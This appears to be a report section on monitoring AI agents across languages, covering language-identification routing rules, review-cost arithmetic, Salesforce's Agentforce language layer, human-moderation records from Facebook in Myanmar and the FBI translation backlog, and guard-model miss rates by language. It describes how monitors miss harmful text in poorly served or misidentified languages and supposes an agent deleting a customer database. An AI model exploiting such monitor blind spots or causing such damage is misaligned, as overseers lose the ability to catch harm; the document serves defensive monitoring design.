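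Even when an identifier has a low false positive rate, most of the messages it labels as a rare language can be in other languages. Suppose 100 of a million messages are in Luganda, and the identifier recognises them all but also labels 0.1% of the rest as Luganda, which is roughly GlotLID's average false positive rate on the 76 widely supported languages. A Luganda-speaking reviewer would then receive about 1,100 messages, only 100 of them in Luganda.

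### A rule for routing messages

With these tools, a developer can send each message to whichever reader is most likely to understand it. The system first normalizes the message and separates commands and code, which the monitor reads as they are. It then identifies the language of the prose, using the conversation as context, and applies a rule like this one:

| Result of identification | What the system does |
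|---|---|
| Confident, and the monitor has tested well in the language | Sends the text to the monitor |
| Confident, and translation has tested well in the language | Translates it for the monitor and keeps the original |
| Any other language, or an uncertain result | Holds the message or sends it to a person who can read it |

The developer should measure detection and false alarm rates to decide which languages go in the first two rows. Mixed text can go to the monitor if it reads every language involved. Requiring two identifiers to agree makes a confident label more reliable but leaves more text in the last row. In Fedorova and colleagues' tests on parliamentary debates, OpenLID-v3 recognised 54% of Serbian sentences in Latin script on its own, and 29% when GlotLID had to agree.

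Uncertain language identification results take up reviewers' time. If a company has 100,000 messages that the monitor can read, and language identification wrongly sends 2% of them to human reviewers, the reviewers receive 2,000 needless cases. At three minutes each, these take 100 hours to review. Reviewers who mostly see needless cases may also stop paying attention.

To weigh this against the harm from letting uncertain text through, suppose there are also 1,000 messages that the monitor reads badly, that identification marks all of them as uncertain, and that ten of them (1%) are harmful. At the invented Swahili rate of 20%, the monitor would catch two of the ten. Reviewers who catch 90% of the harmful messages they read would catch nine. The company would then pay for 3,000 reviews to catch seven more harmful messages, or about 430 reviews for each. That is worth paying for if the harm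 is a deleted customer database, but not if it is a slightly misleading status report.

The company can apply the same reasoning to each message. It should hold a message if

u × h × (0.90 − 0.20) × L > 1

Here u is the probability that the monitor can't read the message well, h is the probability that such a message is harmful, and L is the loss from missing the harm, expressed as an equivalent number of reviews. With h at 1%, a command that could do enough damage to put L at 10,000 should wait for human review if u is above 1.4%. For a routine reply with L at 200, the threshold is 71%. A single confidence threshold for all messages would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Reviewers' time is limited, so the company must also decide how to divide it among languages.

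The opposite error is harder to notice, because a Swahili message that the identifier confidently labels as English never reaches a reviewer. Suppose translation raises the detection rate for harmful Swahili messages from 20% to 70%, but a tenth of them are labelled as English and go to the monitor untranslated. The overall detection rate is then 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20%, or 65%. If all the harmful messages were in the mislabelled tenth, the rate would still be 20%. To find such cases, a developer can run known Swahili messages through the whole system and count how many are misrouted.

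### Salesforce's language layer

Salesforce, a business software company, runs language identification at scale in Agentforce, its platform for AI agents. *How Agentforce Prevents Language Drift in 600K Daily Multilingual AI Workflows* describes how Kaur's engineering team came to stop letting the model choose the language. In early experiments, models sometimes answered in the wrong language even when their instructions named the right one, and occasionally chose a language that wasn't on the approved list.

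Agentforce now sets the language before the model starts to reason. It uses Lingua to identify the user's language more than 600,000 times a day, and 95% of these checks take no more than about 3–4 milliseconds. It records the result in a shared setting that the planner, searches, actions and replies all use. The planner updates this setting when the user switches languages. Previously, if two actions ran at the same time and one fell back to English, the user could receive a reply in two languages. Agentforce fully supports 34 languages and has 26 more in testing.

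Salesforce built this for consistent customer service, and Kaur gives no figures for the accuracy of the identification or its effect on detecting harm. A monitor could still use the shared setting, which supplies the local information that Dent and colleagues recommend and shows which language to expect. But the setting records the language a reply should be in, so a developer would also have to identify the language of the finished reply and treat a mismatch as a warning. The first identification also matters more under this arrangement because, as Kaur notes, a mistake there spreads to every later step.

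A monitor may need to stop when it can't be sure of the language, whereas a customer-service system can carry on with the most likely one. Lingua can withhold an answer when two languages score too closely, which suits a monitor better than a guess. But if that happened in even 2% of Agentforce's daily identifications, it would leave 12,000 uncertain cases a day, far too many for people to review unless the cases were first sorted by what the agent was about to do.

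The two purposes could also conflict. Kaur sees promise in giving the model a working context already in French, instead of only telling it to reply in French. That might produce more natural replies, but if it also led the model to reason in French, a monitor that reads English best would lose some of the benefit of English reasoning.

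## Records of human oversight across languages

A rule that sends difficult messages to someone who reads the language works only if the company has such a person. Social media companies and intelligence agencies have faced this problem for years, and their records show that gaps in language coverage can persist long after the people in charge learn of them.

The comparison with AI monitoring is loose. These institutions oversee people, who have purposes of their own, whereas an AI agent may cause harm by mistake. A social media company earns money from what people post, so it may have reasons to moderate lightly that the developer of an office assistant doesn't. A human reviewer can often spend hours on a post or a phone call, while a monitor may have seconds before a command runs. The records also can't provide an AI monitor's miss rate, because much of what nobody read was probably harmless.

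### Moderators in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish data on content moderation at least once a year, and the largest platforms to publish it twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The largest platforms must also report how many moderators they have for each official EU language and how accurate their automated moderation is in each. The Commission says report formats varied widely until February 2026, when platforms published the first reports on a common template.

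In its first report, from late 2023, X (formerly Twitter) listed 81 moderators for German, 52 for French, two for Italian and one each for Croatian, Dutch, Latvian and Polish. Germany has little more than twice as many people as Poland, so user numbers are unlikely to explain the 81-to-one ratio. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025) finds that languages in "moderation blind spots" on X account for an average of 31% of tweets in the countries where they are official.

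Platforms are also replacing moderators with software. According to Drecksler (2026), Meta cut its EU moderation staff from about 7,700 in March 2026 to roughly 5,900, in line with its plan to shift the work to AI. The total doesn't show which languages lost moderators, but losing one matters far more in a language with only two moderators than in one with many.

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows where the company still relied on people. The table covers posts and other unpaid content that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025.

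| Type of content | Items removed | Share removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All removals | 23.8 million | 81% |

The total understates how much some categories depend on people, because nearly half of it is spam. People made most of the removals for threats and bullying, where the decision usually depends on what the words mean. A shortage of Latvian or Croatian moderators would therefore do the most damage in these categories. The shares don't measure how much harm the software missed, because they cover only content that Facebook took down.

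The common template has fields for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation in each language. Recall is the detection rate, so in principle the template provides what a developer would want to know about a monitor. But to measure recall, a platform needs people who know the language to label a sample that includes posts the software left up. If a platform instead counts how many removals it reverses on appeal, it measures false alarms but not misses, so software that removed almost nothing in Latvian could have an excellent error rate.

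### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook's use in Myanmar grew much faster than the company's ability to review posts in Burmese. Reuters reported in August 2018 that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing problem posts for the company could speak the language. Facebook's own translation tool was a poor substitute for Burmese speakers. Reuters found that it had turned a Burmese post urging people to kill members of a minority into an English sentence about a rainbow.

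In 2017, Myanmar's army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission appointed by the United Nations Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate. It called the company's response "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months. The mission also regretted that Facebook couldn't provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar, which it needed to judge whether the company's response was adequate.

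Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a consultancy. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), BSR concluded that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to foment division and incite violence.

The company then hired reviewers, and in August 2018 it said that it had more than 60 for Burmese and would have at least 100 by the end of the year. It also stopped offering new users Zawgyi, a popular system for typing Burmese that is incompatible with Unicode. Zawgyi uses some of the same code points for different letters, so its text comes out garbled in software that expects Unicode. The four Unicode normalization forms don't fix this, so a program has to detect which system the writer used and convert the text. For Burmese, unlike Swahili, fixing the encoding can therefore make text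 readable to a monitor that can already process the language.

No one can say how much violence more reviewers would have prevented. The UN investigators called for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence offline. Besides reading Burmese, the company also had to decide what to remove and act quickly.

The repair in Burmese didn't prevent a similar failure elsewhere, since adding one language after a disaster doesn't improve moderation in others. A 2023 Amnesty International report, cited by Sabadin and colleagues, found that Meta's moderation systems failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia.

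### The FBI's translation backlog

The FBI's record is longer and has better numbers. The US Justice Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, audited the bureau's translation programme in 2004, 2005 and 2009. Most of the material was audio that the FBI had intercepted while investigating terrorism and foreign spies. Linguists listened first and passed on what seemed important, so investigators usually never learned what was in a call that no linguist had heard.

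The first two rows below come from two reports by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004) and *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005). The 2009 audio figures come from a summary by Privacy SOS, a website about surveillance. The 2009 staffing figures come from *Recent Inspector General Reports Concerning the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Fine, 2010), the Inspector General's testimony to Congress.

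| Audit | Audio nobody had reviewed | Share of audio collected | Linguists | Time to hire a contract linguist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 499,611 hours | 30% | 1,214 | 13 months |
| 2005 | 707,742 hours | 27% | 1,338 | 16 months |
| 2009 | 1.2 million hours | 25% | 1,298 | 19 months |

The periods and counting methods differ, so small changes in the shares mean little. But the number of unreviewed hours more than doubled while the share hardly fell. The FBI assumes for planning that one linguist can review 1,000 hours of audio a year, so clearing the 2004 backlog would have taken about 500 linguists a full year, while new recordings kept arriving.

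Money alone didn't solve the problem. Annual funding for the programme, excluding the salaries of permanent linguists, rose from $21.5 million in 2001 to nearly $70 million in 2004. The FBI hired 626 linguists between September 2001 and April 2004, but departures reduced the net gain to 331. Meanwhile, audio in the main counterterrorism languages grew by 45% in two years. Hiring was slow because candidates had to pass language tests, a polygraph and a background check, and the FBI competed with other agencies for the same people. A consulting firm found that applications spent over 70% of the processing time waiting for someone to work on them. In 2008, according to Fine, the FBI met its hiring targets in only two of 14 critical languages.

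The FBI and the Inspector General never agreed on how much counterterrorism audio the bureau had left unreviewed. The FBI's raw data showed nearly 47,000 hours in September 2008. After removing duplicates, inactive cases and recordings in English from one collection system, the FBI put the figure at 4,770 hours. Inspector General Fine thought the true figure was between the two. In its reply to Congress, the Department of Justice (2010) maintained that the audit had counted copies of recordings that linguists had already reviewed, and that the FBI was reviewing more than 99% of its counterterrorism audio.

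A tenfold disagreement after three audits is a sign of poor records. In 2004, the FBI tracked its backlog only in counterterrorism cases, and by case instead of by language, so it couldn't easily see in which languages it was falling behind. Its field offices still reported their workload by hand in 2009. An AI developer can avoid these problems with little effort by logging the language of every message and whether anyone who reads that language has checked it.

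The FBI gave each counterterrorism case one of five priority levels to decide what linguists should review first. By its own refined count, the counterterrorism audio backlog grew from 2,504 hours in July 2004 to 8,354 in March 2005, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. None of it was at the top level, but 72% was at the second level and 27% at the third. The priorities evidently kept the most urgent cases from falling behind. Oddly, very little of the backlog was at the bottom two levels, where one would expect linguists to fall behind first. Perhaps those cases produced little audio, or the levels below the top had little influence on what linguists reviewed. In June 2004, the translation office still didn't have a complete list of the Al Qaeda cases it was supposed to put first.

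For counterintelligence, by contrast, the Department of Justice said that the FBI couldn't review all of the audio, and that its policy was to leave some lower-priority recordings unreviewed and keep them in case later evidence made them relevant. That policy is sensible for an investigation that may last for years. Applied to an AI agent, it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting a database, although the stored record would help explain the deletion afterwards.

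The FBI also had to guess a recording's value from the case it belonged to, because nobody had listened to it yet. A developer is in a better position because it can rank unread messages by the commands that accompany them.

By 2008, software was choosing much of what FBI staff read. *F.B.I. Is Slow to Translate Intelligence, Report Says*, a news story reposted on LINGUIST List, reports that the bureau's intake of electronic files nearly tripled that year. Privacy SOS reports that 14.2 million of 46 million files went unreviewed. The Department of Justice replied that opening every file would waste money because automated tools picked out the ones worth reading. That may well be true, but if such a tool works worse in Pashto than in Arabic, it will miss more of the important Pashto files, and linguists won't notice because they never see the files it missed.

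Some of the most effective remedies involved sorting the recordings. Much of the intercepted audio turned out to be in English, so in 2002 the FBI set up a separate facility where people who spoke only English could review it. The Washington field office began removing certain unintelligible recordings before linguists heard them. In April 2004 alone, this removed almost 30,000 calls totaling more than 1,800 hours, nearly two years of work for one linguist. A secure network also let a linguist in one city work on recordings from another.

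Because storage was limited, the FBI's computers automatically deleted old recordings to make room for new ones, sometimes before anyone had listened to them. Archived copies existed but didn't show whether a linguist had reviewed them. In three of the eight offices that auditors tested in 2004, the computers had potentially deleted unreviewed Al Qaeda recordings. The 2005 tests found no such deletions in counterterrorism cases, but six of eight offices had lost unreviewed counterintelligence recordings from active storage. FBI policy in 2004 also required linguists to review Al Qaeda audio within 12 hours, but 36% of the sessions sent to headquarters that April took longer than that just to arrive. A developer who holds uncertain messages for review should check that none can expire or go through unread when the queue is full.

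None of the four offices in the 2004 audit had fully completed the required reviews of new linguists' translations, because supervisors needed the same linguists for current cases. Of the 151 reviews of more experienced linguists that these offices had completed, 17 (11%) had unsatisfactory results. The FBI later created a dedicated quality-control unit, but Fine (2009), in *Top Management and Performance Challenges in the Department of Justice*, still found numerous linguists whose work nobody had checked for more than three years. These reviews assessed translations and didn't measure how often linguists missed something important, but they suggest that a developer should test its human reviewers in each language before assuming that they catch 90% of the harm they read.

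### False alarms against speakers of poorly served languages

A weak monitor can miss harm done to people whose language it reads badly, and it can flag their harmless messages. Sabadin and colleagues argue that both errors come from judging a text by its vocabulary instead of by what it does. They cite research in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labeled offensive. People who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. African American English is a variety of English, so the problem can't be only a shortage of training text.

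They also tested five open systems in 11 languages. One set of items contained hateful statements without slurs or swear words. The other contained harmless statements that resemble hate, such as posts that quote an insult to condemn it. The table shows two of the guard models.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless items flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful items missed | PolyGuard-Qwen: harmless items flagged | PolyGuard-Qwen: hateful items missed |
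|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 64% | 3% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

The false alarm rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary messages, because the harmless items were chosen to be confusing. Both guards were also built to judge requests to an AI model, not hate speech on social media.

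Both guards flagged the fewest harmless items in Hindi, the language in which they missed the most hate. If a company published only false alarm rates, Hindi speakers would appear to get the best treatment. Another of the systems, a toxicity classifier, missed only 19% of the hateful Hindi items, so software can read Hindi written in Latin letters.

Sabadin and colleagues conclude that PolyGuard-Qwen fails Arabic speakers in both ways, because its false alarm rate is highest in Arabic and its miss rate there is well above that in most other languages. The evidence is stronger for the miss rate. By their own calculation, each guard's false alarm rates varied across the 11 languages no more than chance would produce, while the miss rates varied much more.

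Anyone who compares languages can use their method for telling real differences from chance. Suppose a monitor has a 10% error rate in each of ten languages, and a developer tests it on 100 items per language. By chance alone, the best and worst results will differ by about nine points on average, and with 400 items per language, by almost five. To check whether chance could explain an observed gap, the developer can randomly shuffle the results among the languages many times, keeping the number of items in each language fixed, and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the observed one. If items come from the same template, the developer should shuffle whole templates.

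The same problem affects the assured rate, which depends on the worst language. The lowest measured detection rate is partly due to chance, so a developer might spend its whole review budget on a language that just had an unlucky test. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that testing about 200 items per language gives an 80% chance of noticing one language with a 20% error rate when the normal rate is 10%. Noticing a 15% error rate takes about 800 items per language.

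Two of the three researchers founded or co-founded Tuteliq, a company that develops software for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third advises it. They disclose these ties, and they used public tests and no Tuteliq product. Their results are reasonable evidence that existing systems serve languages unequally, but the researchers didn't test whether a monitor that looks for behaviour would do better.

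### Is extra review unfair?

Sabadin and colleagues recommend that platforms send uncertain cases in poorly served languages to people who speak them, instead of letting software act alone. One objection is that Swahili speakers then bear the consequences of the company's failure to build a monitor that reads Swahili. Their work takes longer, and strangers read far more of what the assistant writes for them (72% in the three-language example, against none for English speakers). Those messages can easily reveal the user's health, debts or quarrels with a colleague.

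The objection is serious, but the alternatives are also unequal. If the company lets uncertain Swahili messages through, its Swahili-speaking customers get less protection. If it blocks those messages automatically, the assistant keeps stopping for these customers without good reason. Changing the monitor's threshold reduces one problem but worsens the other.

The case for singling out Swahili speakers for review depends largely on who would suffer from a missed harm. If the most likely harm is that the assistant deletes the customer's own files, the review protects the same person who gives up some privacy, and many customers might accept that exchange. The case is much weaker if the harm would probably fall on the company or on third parties, because Swahili speakers would then be giving up privacy for other people's benefit.

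A developer can reduce this burden by holding messages only before risky actions, which would keep routine replies in Swahili as private as routine replies in English. It can also hide the customer's name from reviewers while showing them the command and the surrounding text. If the developer publishes how often reviewers read messages in each language and how long customers wait, Swahili speakers could compare their treatment with everyone else's.

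Extra review is easier to justify as a temporary measure while the developer improves the monitor. The FBI's backlog lasted through three audits and years of promised improvements, so a developer should set a date for retesting the monitor in Swahili and reserve money to fix it. Otherwise, the company may rely on reviewers indefinitely, and strangers will keep reading its Swahili-speaking customers' messages.
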